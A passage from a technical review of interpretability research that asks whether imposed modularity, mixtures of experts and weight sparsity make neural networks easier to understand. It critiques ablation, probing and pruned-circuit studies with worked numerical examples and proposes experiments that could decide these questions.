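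| Version of the network | Accuracy of final answers | Faithfulness of modules (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible "count" module that can see the picture | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" only adds up the probabilities of the boxes | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| "Count" also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with each module limited to its own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same, with extra supervision instead of the word limit | 69.6% | 0.36 |
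| Same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate network was also the least faithful. Its "count" module had access to the visual features of the objects, so it could do some of the finding and filtering itself. In one example, the "find" module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but "count" still produced the right number.

Information also leaked through the word representations. Language models represent each word in the context of its sentence, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may already include the colour. The "find" module can then select only the red cars, which leaves nothing for "filter" to remove. The researchers prevented this by hiding the rest of the sentence from the module.

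For the extra supervision, they first trained "find" and "filter" on simpler questions from another dataset that marks where the objects are. Together with the word limit, this raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The modules still made many mistakes, especially with unusual objects. "Find" scored an average of 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

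A similar network for questions about text gave similar results. Supervising some of its modules lowered a measure of error from 11.2 to 6.5 without reducing accuracy. The choice of modules also affected this error. Without modules for sorting and comparing, "find" has to pick out the longest touchdown by itself instead of finding all the touchdowns, and the error was 8.4.

The jump from 0.11 to 0.28 needed no extra supervision, only changes to what information "count" received and what it could compute. Like Béna and Goodman's results, this suggests that separation works when it keeps a module from getting the information it would need to do another module's job.

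### The case for specialisation

Negative results like these could come from testing for the wrong kind of job. Golechha and colleagues looked for modules that handle particular classes of image, and the February version left the search for broader themes to future work. Modules might also specialize in features smaller than a class, such as wheels or wings. Ablating a module that detects wheels would affect several classes, so it would not appear specialized in a test based on classes.

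Béna and Goodman found that when each module had its own output, one module often recognised both digits and made all the decisions, while the other supplied context. Their measures gave such networks low scores for specialisation, although deciding and supplying context are arguably different jobs.

The choice of measure can also change which units are grouped together. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) grouped units either by what activates them or by what they affect. Methods of the same type usually agreed, but the two types agreed little with each other. A network could therefore have one set of modules for processing inputs and a different set for producing outputs.

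This argument is reasonable, but it makes specialisation hard to disprove, because after any negative result someone could propose another way of dividing the task. A defender of specialisation needs to say beforehand what the modules should do, and then show that groups of units in an ordinary network do it less well.

Defenders can also argue that the separation was too weak or of the wrong kind. Béna and Goodman did get specialised modules when almost nothing passed between them. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, a penalty on wiring length produced modules that controlled movement along different axes, though this is a favourable case because the two axes are easy to separate.

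Another approach is to penalise shared information directly. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) does this for two groups of units in a recurrent network. In one task, the network had to remember two independent things. Units responded to a mixture of both without the penalty, but when it was added, the groups took on different functions before their wiring separated. If this order is typical, separate wiring may be more a result of specialisation than a cause of it.

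Rossigneux and Haroun instead made the modules compete, so that only the one with the strongest response stays active. Training rewards a clear winner on each photograph and roughly equal use of all the modules overall, but the competition doesn't use the class labels. Mutual information rose to 0.649, about 13 times the value with the clusterability penalty, and accuracy was about one percentage point below the ordinary network's. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. A learned router like those in mixtures of experts did about as well with four modules.

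The ablation results are less clear. The researchers assigned each class to the module that most often had the strongest response to it. They then removed each module and compared how many percentage points of accuracy were lost on its own classes and on all the others.

| Layer and network | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
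| Second layer, clusterability penalty | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Second layer, competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Third layer, ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Third layer, clusterability penalty | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Third layer, competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

The ordinary network also shows a gap, even though it has no imposed modules, only arbitrary blocks of units. This is probably because each class is assigned to the block that responds most strongly to it, and removing that block will tend to hurt that class more than other classes. Competition barely widened the gap in the second layer but more than doubled it in the third.

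The clusterability penalty also roughly doubled the gap in both layers, which is the best sign so far that separating the wiring affects what modules do. But the penalised networks divided the classes very unevenly. In the third layer, the classes were spread about as unevenly as if fewer than two of the four modules had any. It is hard to say that such a network divides the task into four jobs, even if one or two of its modules matter a lot for some classes.

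### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would need a task whose parts are known in advance at several levels of detail. Béna and Goodman's task would work if it used four digits instead of two. A module could then specialise in a position, in certain digits, in working out whether a digit is odd or even, or in making the final choice. The researchers would write down which of these they were going to test before training.

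They would then train ordinary networks and networks with increasingly separate modules, all of the same size and with similar accuracy. Each module would receive all four digits in some networks and only one in others. Some networks would have barely enough units for the task, and others would have plenty. This would show whether separation has an effect by itself or only when inputs or capacity are limited.

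To make the comparison fair, the researchers would use half of the data to search the ordinary networks for the groups of units that look most specialised, rather than dividing the units arbitrarily. They would then ablate both these groups and the imposed modules on the other half. If the imposed modules did better, and their advantage grew as the modules shared fewer connections, then separating the wiring would produce specialisation. If the groups found in ordinary networks did just as well, imposed modularity could still save researchers the search, but it would not have given the network a clearer division of labour.

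## Do units carry fewer meanings when structure is imposed?

A module without a clear job could still be easy to study if each of its units had a single meaning. Separate wiring doesn't guarantee this, because unrelated features can share a unit even inside a perfectly separate module. Structured networks might still have fewer of these mixed units in practice, and researchers have looked for this mostly in mixtures of experts and weight-sparse transformers. Units in both seem to carry fewer meanings than units in dense networks, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

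### Toy networks with experts

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) adapted the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress many features into a few hidden dimensions and then try to reconstruct the features. They divided the hidden dimensions among experts. For each input, a router picks the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and only those experts reconstruct the features.

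In the main comparison, every network had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The dense network kept the dimensions together, while the others split them into 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 experts with 2, or 20 experts with 1. The researchers estimated how many features each network represented per dimension, where anything above 1 means superposition. This number was highest in the dense network and fell as the number of experts rose.

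Routing helps because features in different experts can't interfere. In the extreme case, every combination of active features could have its own expert. Chaudhari and colleagues show that such a network wouldn't need superposition, as long as no input has more active features than an expert has dimensions. But with 100 features and up to 5 active at once, it would need about 75 million experts.

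Some of the improvement came with a loss of accuracy. The dense network had the lowest error however rare the features were, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. In a smaller comparison with 20 features and 6 dimensions, the dense network represented 10 features and a network with three experts represented 8. Representing fewer features requires less superposition, so part of the reduction may come from features that the network never learned.

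There may also be a problem with the measure, which is

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_e p_e \, \frac{\lVert W^e \rVert^2}{m}$$

Here $W^e$ contains the weights of expert $e$, $m$ is the number of dimensions per expert, and $p_e$ is how much the router uses that expert. Dividing by $k$ is right if $p_e$ is the probability that the router picks the expert, because these probabilities sum to $k$. But Chaudhari and colleagues also describe $p_e$ as an average routing weight, and those weights sum to 1. In that case, the formula understates superposition by a factor of 2 in the 10-expert network and 5 in the 20-expert network. The result for the 4-expert network, where $k = 1$, holds either way.

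Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition, and they note that units can stay mixed even without superposition. Even by their definition, few features in a larger experiment had a dimension to themselves. They trained 100 networks, each with 10 experts of 10 dimensions, on 100 features. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature monosemantically and 387 represented just one. Altogether, the experts had 706 monosemantic features in 10,000 dimensions.

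### Probing single neurons in language models

Toy networks with made-up features may not resemble language models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) therefore compared 12 real models, six mixtures of experts and six dense.

The researchers measured how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. The 58 concepts included parts of speech, LaTeX superscripts, loops in code and words in capitals. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They ranked the neurons in a dense layer or a single expert by how much their average activation differed between the two halves. Then they trained a linear probe to detect the concept from the top $k$ neurons alone, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 64. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with 64, a single neuron tracks the concept, but if detection takes dozens of neurons, the concept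 is spread across them.

Probes that used one neuron often had an F1 score close to 1 on the mixtures of experts, but did much worse on the dense models. The gap was smaller for larger $k$.

The total number of parameters doesn't seem to explain the difference. OLMoE-1B-7B has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. It scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion. Scores also tended to rise as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which sends each token to 2 of the 8 experts in a layer, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128.

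### How the test could favour experts

The probes on a dense layer had to work for all tokens, but the probes on an expert received only the tokens that the router had sent there. Herbst and colleagues chose this setup to measure what the expert itself represents, and they acknowledge that the router has already filtered the input. However, the router may be mostly responsible for detecting the concept.

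Suppose the 5,000 tokens include 2,500 superscripts, and the router sends 2,000 of these to one expert along with 100 other tokens. A probe that ignored the neurons and labeled every token a superscript would be right on 2,000 of that expert's 2,100 tokens. It would also have no misses, because the 500 superscripts sent to other experts aren't counted, so its F1 score would be 0.98. On the original balanced tokens, the same probe would score 0.67. Herbst and colleagues describe balancing the tokens before this filtering but not after it, so a high score could reflect how the router sorted the tokens instead of a neuron's meaning.

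The researchers also reported only the best result for each concept. They chose it from all the layers in a dense model, and from all the experts in all the layers in a mixture of experts. The table shows how much this differs between models, assuming routers spread tokens evenly.

| Model | Experts used per token | Layers or experts to choose from | Average test tokens for each |
|---|---|---|---|
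| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 313 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 78 |

Luck raises the best probe's score more when there are more probes and each is tested on fewer tokens. If every probe would be right 80% of the time on unlimited text, the best of OLMo-7B's 32 probes would be right on about 82% of its test tokens, and the best of OLMoE's 1,024 on about 90%. These estimates assume that the probes' errors are independent and that the researchers picked the best probes by their test scores, which they seem to have done but don't state.

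The same problem affects the trend with sparser routing. In these models, sparser routing comes with more candidates and fewer tokens, so the best scores would tend to rise even if neurons in all three mixtures mixed meanings to the same degree.

But luck alone can't explain near-perfect scores. If every probe on Qwen3-30B-A3B made random predictions, the best would be right only about 71% of the time on balanced tokens. Luck combined with unbalanced tokens could produce much higher scores. OLMoE also has about a million neurons in its experts, three times as many as OLMo-7B has in the corresponding layers, so it has more chances to contain a good neuron for any given concept.

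Herbst and colleagues match models by parameters used per token where possible, and the OLMo comparison controls for total parameters. They don't describe a control for the filtering or for the number of candidates. They also say some superposition probably remains, and they don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

The test couldn't show that a neuron responds to only one concept, because it checks whether some neuron tracks a chosen concept. The tokens for the LaTeX concepts came from scientific papers, so a neuron that responded to both superscripts and cooking terms could have passed as a superscript neuron. The same limitation applies to the test's results for dense models.

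### Whether an expert has one job

Herbst and colleagues also argue that a single label can describe a whole expert. They gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert had an especially large effect on the residual stream, and asked it to describe the expert's role in a sentence. A language model then used this description to distinguish 10 more such passages from 10 passages on which other experts were active. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. They often referred to narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or continuing the names of chemicals, instead of broad subjects.

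To test the labels further, the researchers wrote new sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE. On sentences that matched its label, an expert was usually among the eight largest contributors in its layer to the target word. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per layer for each token, so being in the top eight means little more than being selected by the router. This is still some evidence for the labels, since the router would select an arbitrary expert only 12.5% of the time. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, which is no more often than expected by chance.

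The labels also cover only a small part of what each expert does. An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 tokens in a sample of 2 million, but the researchers wrote and scored each label using just 30 passages where the expert's output peaked.

*RouterInterp*, published in October 2026, presents evidence that experts handle collections of unrelated features. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would cover about 16.6 groups. Experts averaged 11.3 groups in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and spices and herbs.

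The researchers suggest two reasons for this. Unrelated features rarely occur together, so one expert can handle several of them with little interference, just as they can share a unit. Training also usually penalises a router for using some experts much more than others. If the text in a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject across many experts to avoid the penalty.

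They also retested the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues on 15 passages where the model used the expert, not just those with the expert's strongest responses, and 85 where it didn't. The labels scored 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE, compared with 0.492 and 0.602 for labels that combined many features. They caution that these scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Answering yes every time scores 0.67 when half the passages are positive, but only 0.26 when 15% are.

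The two accounts may be partly compatible, because *RouterInterp* groups features by subject. An expert that closed brackets in LaTeX, computer code and legal citations would have one task but features in several groups. The researchers leave open whether experts group inputs by content or by the processing the inputs need, though spices and preprocessor directives have no obvious task in common. Individual neurons could also each have a single meaning in an expert that handles many subjects, so these results don't contradict the probing results.

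In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three models exam questions from nine subject areas and found that some experts ranked near the top in almost every area, which is also hard to reconcile with narrow experts. The layers they list had between two and five of these broad experts. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts the router chooses from received 70.5% of the routing weight. In OLMoE, the share was between 30% and 44%. These experts tended to handle words such as "which", "suppose" and "the".

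Suppressing these experts in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced its accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with suppressing other experts that the model uses equally often, so the drop may only show that the model depends on the experts it uses most. They also measured routing, by default, at the last token of each prompt. If the prompts end the same way in every subject, that alone could make the same experts appear in every area.

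### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid some of these problems by testing each description both on text where the weight should matter and on text where it should not. They ablate a weight and give a second language model short passages around the tokens where the predictions change most. This model writes a short Python function that should return true wherever the weight matters. For one weight, the function checks whether the token is "import" or "from". They generate 100 functions for each weight and keep the best.

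To score a function, they need the model's loss in four conditions. $L_0$ is the normal loss, and $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the function is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ is the loss with it restored only where the function is false. They then calculate

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

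Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3408, the inverse is 0.2. The final score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. A weight passes if the score is at least 0.75 and the function is true for no more than half of all tokens. Without the limit on tokens, a function that was true everywhere would pass but explain nothing.

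In the strictest test, the researchers rescored each function on ten new samples of text. They counted a weight only if its average score passed and was reliably higher than they would expect from an uninterpretable weight.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
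| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the nonzero weights that the researchers sampled. The two story models, which Drori trained, give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's share was less than twice the dense model's on one new sample, but more than six times as large on the strictest test. The gap widens because the scores of dense weights depend more on which text the researchers use. In Pythia-70m, about half of the variation in scores came from the choice of text, compared with 10% to 15% in the sparse models.

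These results support both sides of the argument, because sparsity removes most of the work of explaining the model, but about nine in ten of the remaining weights still have no short, reliable description. Suppose each story model had a million weights and the sampled rates held throughout. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero and need no explanation, which leaves 20,000. Roughly 1,900 of those would have a reliable description and 18,000 would not. In the dense model, about 985,000 weights would lack a reliable description.

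Better descriptions might explain more of the weights. The functions can refer only to tokens, so they can't express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person". The share of weights that passed varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models wrote the functions, but it was always higher in the sparse models. Whether a weight passes also depends on the size of its effect. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test, while the dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large.

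A unit can have several meanings even when each of its weights has one description. In the small example where a unit computes $x_1 - x_2$, each incoming weight carries one feature but the unit carries two. In other cases, the weights have related descriptions. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and the descriptions of its nine incoming weights include one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

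### Mixed units and spread-out features

Gao and colleagues report that polysemantic nodes remain in their weight-sparse models. Even in the small circuit for closing strings, only some nodes had exactly the same meaning throughout the training text. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in dense models.

They suggest two possible causes. Sharing a few nodes between concepts may work better for the model than giving every concept its own node. Or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, while sparse autoencoders can have millions of features. Training wider models could help distinguish these explanations. The mixing should eventually disappear if narrowness is the cause, but some should remain if sharing works better.

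The rule that every neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights may also make the models look more mixed than necessary. Gao and colleagues suspect it preserves some irrelevant neurons.

A label for a single unit can also fail because one feature is spread over several units. In 2023 Liu and colleagues used BIMT to train a small transformer that receives one example of the rule $y = wx$ and has to apply the rule to a new $x$, so it needs to work out the slope $w$. Several active units were correlated with $w$, but no single one determined it exactly. Each of two pairs of units jointly encoded information about $w$ in a nonlinear way.

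For example, suppose one unit has the same activation for slopes of 1.4 and 2.6, and a second unit is more active for one of them. Both units might respond only to the slope, and so be monosemantic, but a researcher would have to read them together to recover the slope.

An earlier design changed how neurons respond instead of how they connect. As Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim recount, Elhage and other researchers introduced the softmax linear unit in 2022. More neurons then responded to a single understandable concept, and the language model predicted text as well as before. The unit multiplies each neuron's activation by its softmax share:

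$$x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Suppose a layer has four neurons. A feature that gives one neuron an activation of 4 and the others 0 produces an output of about 3.8 on that neuron. A feature that gives all four an activation of 2 has the same total squared activation, but produces an output of only 0.5 on each. Features that have their own neuron therefore produce a stronger signal.

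However, the weak outputs are still not zero. Transformers usually rescale their activations to a standard size at several points, which could amplify a faint, spread-out pattern. The network could then store some features in patterns that labelling neurons one at a time would miss, so a larger share of readable neurons doesn't rule out hidden features. This is less of a concern for the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, because most of the activations inside their layers are exactly zero.

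### Counting the meanings of a typical unit

To settle the question, researchers would need to count how many unrelated features affect a typical unit, rather than measure how well the best unit matches a chosen concept. They could train a dense model, a mixture of experts and a weight-sparse model on the same text until all three predicted it equally well. Then they would pick units at random and describe when each one matters, adding descriptions until they accounted for, say, 90% of the effect of ablating the unit, measured on new text. The number of unrelated descriptions would be the unit's number of meanings. This would extend Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's scoring method from single weights to whole units.

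The mixture of experts would also need a control for its router. Researchers could divide each dense layer into as many blocks as there are experts and test each block only on the tokens where it responds most strongly. If the units in these blocks had as few meanings as those in the experts, the experts' advantage would come from filtering the tokens rather than from how they represent them.

A low count could also mean that a network represents fewer features overall, as some of the toy mixtures of experts did. Matching the models' performance wouldn't rule this out, because two models can predict text equally well while relying on different features. Nobody has a complete list of the features in ordinary text, so researchers would have to repeat the count on artificial text generated from a known list of features and check how many each network had learned.

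## Is the tidy picture true of the network?

A network with few connections is easy to draw clearly, but the drawing can look like a convincing explanation while misdescribing how the network reaches its answers. Some of the order in the drawing may come from where researchers placed the units, and some from the algorithm that chose which units to leave out.

### Uncrossing two wires

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

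$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

Suppose a network has two inputs a distance of 1 apart, a hidden unit directly above each input, and an output above the midpoint. The layers are also 1 apart. Suppose training connects the left input to the right hidden unit and the right input to the left one, each with a weight of 1, so that the two wires cross. Under the wiring cost that Liu and colleagues use in BIMT, a wire's length is its horizontal distance plus its vertical distance. Each wire therefore has length 1 + 1 = 2, and the pair costs 4.

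Now swap the hidden units and let each keep its connections. Both wires run straight up, each has length 1, and the pair costs 2. The wires to the output have length 1.5 before and after the swap, so their cost stays the same. With inputs as rows and hidden units as columns, the weights change as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \longrightarrow \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

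Inputs of 3 and 1 give an output of 2 in both versions. Although one version is drawn more tidily, the two match on all other inputs too, because each hidden unit still receives the same signal and has the same effect on the output.

A modularity score can change along with the drawing. If a researcher assigns the left units to one module and the right units to another in advance, the first layer's clusterability goes from 0 to 1 with the swap. A measure that searches for the best grouping avoids this problem, because the order of the units doesn't affect which groups exist. A layer of ten units can be drawn in 3,628,800 orders, and some will look much more organised than others even though the network computes the same function in every case.

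The thickness of the lines can mislead too. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) notes that scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down leaves a network's function unchanged. With a ReLU, for example, incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 4 and 1/4. A wiring penalty removes most of this freedom, since for connections of equal length the penalty is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second.

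Swaps during training can affect the network itself as well as the drawing, because the wires they shorten have a lower penalty from then on and are more likely to be kept. But the benefit may be mostly visual. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to output $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$, using five versions of their method. The version with both the distance penalty and the swaps gave the clearest drawing, with two parallel modules. When they deleted the smallest weights, however, the version without swaps performed about as well.

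### What the lines leave out

A drawing can show which parts of a network connect. If no path leads from an input to an output, the output can't depend on that input, wherever the units are drawn. This is why the split between $(x_1, x_3)$ and $(x_2, x_4)$ in one of the BIMT formula networks was informative.

The argument only works if the connections that seem to be missing from the drawings are also missing from the network. Liu and colleagues draw every weight as a line, with a thickness proportional to the weight's size relative to the largest in its layer. They explain that the drawings look sparse because the thinnest lines are invisible. Suppose a unit receives one connection of weight 1, the largest in the layer, and 400 connections of weight 0.01. If all the inputs are 1, the invisible connections contribute 4 in total and the visible one contributes 1. The wiring penalty makes such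 an extreme case unlikely, and a researcher can check for it by deleting the faint connections and running the network again.

In a weight-sparse model, the missing connections are exactly zero. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes this as the method's big advantage, because no signal can pass through a missing connection.

Even a complete set of lines doesn't show what a unit computes. For example, suppose a unit receives two yes-or-no inputs, each with weight 1. With a bias of 0, its activation is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, which counts how many inputs are on. With a bias of −1, its activation is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 only if both are on. The lines are the same in both cases, so a researcher has to read the weights and bias or test the unit to find out which function it computes.

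### A change of one part in a million

Liu and colleagues also tested how much the final drawing depends on a network's random starting weights. They took one initial network for the task of adding on a 59-hour clock, added random noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$ to its parameters, and trained it again. Most of the modules ended up in the same positions, but the connections from the second layer to the output looked quite different. The researchers conjecture that training has many branching points, where a tiny difference can lead to a different solution.

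They reply that all these networks still had similar tree structures that a person could interpret. Networks with entirely different starting weights also shared some features. The same small pattern, with three units in the first layer feeding one unit in the second, appeared many times, and the number of modules was usually odd. The researchers take the odd number as support for their comparison to a majority vote, but the support is weak because the modules add up graded scores, so ties would be rare with an even number too.

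Each drawing can be an accurate picture of the network it came from, but the sensitivity limits what a researcher can conclude from a single drawing. The tree shape may reflect something about the task, whereas the exact wiring near the output is partly an accident of training. A researcher who explained that wiring in one network would have to explain it again after retraining, even from almost identical starting weights.

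### How people read a network drawing

In *The Effect of Spatial Arrangement on Judgments and Errors in Interpreting Graphs*, McGrath, Blythe and Krackhardt (1997) drew one social network in five arrangements and showed each of 80 graduate students three of the drawings. The students' judgements about who was prominent, who acted as a bridge between others and which people formed groups changed with the arrangement, although the connections were always the same.

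As Huang and colleagues (2007) point out in *Sociogram Drawing Conventions*, those properties depend entirely on the connections. The students were therefore getting some of their answers from how the network was drawn rather than from the network itself. According to Dwyer and colleagues (2009), one reason is that people take units drawn close together to be a group, whether or not the connections support it.

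Nearness is better evidence of connection in a BIMT drawing than in an arbitrary one, because the training penalty favours placing strongly connected units near each other. But the penalty doesn't require each cluster to have a single job, so the drawing alone doesn't show that it does. Golechha and colleagues trained modules that would look just as neat in a drawing but were no more specialised than groups of units in ordinary networks.

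This evidence is indirect, because the students were reading a social network, not an explanation of a computation. Interpretability researchers also have more training and can check what they think they see. Bae, Cave and colleagues add that people's perception of network drawings is still poorly understood. But the experiment shows that a reader's impression of groups can't count as evidence that the groups exist.

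### A chip whose design is known

A researcher who misreads a neural network may never find out, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a computer chip. The chip, the MOS 6502, ran early home computers, and a nearly identical version, the 6507, ran the Atari game console. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, and an earlier project had reconstructed its wiring from photographs so accurately that a simulation could run the original games.

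Jonas and Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to the simulated chip while it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record all 3,510 transistors and disable any of them.

Disabling transistors one at a time is equivalent to ablation. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These 385 carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need while starting up and another doesn't. So a transistor whose loss stops only *Donkey Kong* still isn't a "Donkey Kong transistor".

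Recording the transistors was misleading in a similar way. A few switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel. Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they picked out had no direct role in setting brightness, though a neuroscientist might have labelled them brightness detectors. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. A method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

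The chip is also modular by design. Each module has a name and a known place on the silicon, but engineers understand the chip because they also know how each module's outputs depend on its inputs and could build the same function in other ways. The analyses of the chip's wiring and activity found real structure but did not recover that knowledge.

There are good reasons not to apply this result too directly to neural networks. A game on the chip is a program stored in memory, so no part of the wiring is specific to *Donkey Kong*. A trained network's skills are in its weights, so it is more plausible that removing some weights would show which ones a skill depends on. Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that their experiments used a narrow range of behaviour. They say that disabling transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation. The narrow coding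 tasks of Gao and colleagues are closer to that case, since most require only one simple choice.

### Pruned circuits that the full model doesn't use

A circuit drawing leaves out most of the network, and the choice of what to leave out can mislead readers more than the layout does. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori tested whether the pruning method of Gao and colleagues finds circuits that the full model uses. The models had two layers and were trained on about 2 billion tokens of simple stories.

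The circuits looked convincing. In one that recognised questions, a node's activation rose for words such as "do" and fell for pronouns such as "you", and earlier words had more effect. The circuit therefore treated "do you" as the start of a question and "you do" as the start of a statement. Drori then ran four tests of whether such circuits were faithful.

The first used a nonsensical task. In the ordinary version, the model reads a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods," and has to continue with "she", or with "he" if the name is male. Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones, a rule the model would not have learned from any story. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of more than 95% for the "correct" word. The ordinary task needed about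 10 nodes for a similar loss.

The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, as Drori says, but 30 nodes is still very few. The result is less surprising given how many circuits the algorithm can choose from. Even 1,000 nodes contain more than $10^{57}$ sets of 30, and for almost any simple behaviour, some set may produce it by chance. Drori cites earlier work in which a similar search found parts of randomly weighted networks that performed well on vision tasks.

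One circuit for the sensible pronoun task was missing an important step. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token to the name. The circuit included none of the query or key nodes that direct this attention, so the head spread its attention evenly over the text. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes were strongly active on names and almost inactive on other tokens. With eight tokens, an even average keeps an eighth of the name's signal and adds almost nothing from the other tokens. A researcher studying only the circuit would conclude that the model averages over the text, but the full model attends specifically to the name.

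### Nodes that change their meaning

Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit and the full model. One was active on male names in the full model, with a positive activation, but in the circuit it was active on female names, with a negative activation.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the node receives a signal $n$ that is 1 for any name and a signal $f$ that is 1 for female names, and computes

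$$a = n - f$$

The node's activation is 1 for male names and 0 for female names. If pruning sets $n$ to zero, the activation becomes $-f$, which is 0 for male names and −1 for female names, so the node's label changes from "male name" to "female name". The damage is mild in this case because the activations for male and female names still differ by 1, and later nodes could use that difference.

Two of Drori's other cases are more serious. In one circuit, the sign of a node's activation at the last token depended on the gender of the first name in the sentence, and the node raised or lowered the probability of "him" accordingly. In the full model, its activation at that token didn't depend on the first name. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. The full model can't have used either node the way the circuit did.

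### A shortcut the full model doesn't take

The last test used sentences with two names in which the pronoun refers to the first, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In every sentence Drori used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

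The rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

| Rule or model | Names of opposite gender | Names of the same gender |
|---|---|---|
| Match the first name | Always right | Always right |
| Choose the opposite of the second name | Always right | Always wrong |
| Full model with 3,072 channels | Right 89% of the time | Right 81% of the time |

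The full model must rely mainly on the first name, or it would fail on names of the same gender. Drori ran the pruning algorithm on this model 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender, so they contained only the rule based on the second name.

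The pruning algorithm was supposed to find how an existing model does the task, not learn the task from scratch. That model handles both kinds of sentence, so it is fair to expect pruning to find the right rule even from examples that fit both rules. The full model may also make some use of the second name, which would explain why it does slightly worse when the names have the same gender. In that case, the mechanism in these circuits would be real, but only a minor influence in the full model.

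### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

Part of the explanation is a step called layer normalisation. Before a transformer turns its residual stream into a prediction, it divides the activations by their typical size. In a simple version, this is the square root of their average square:

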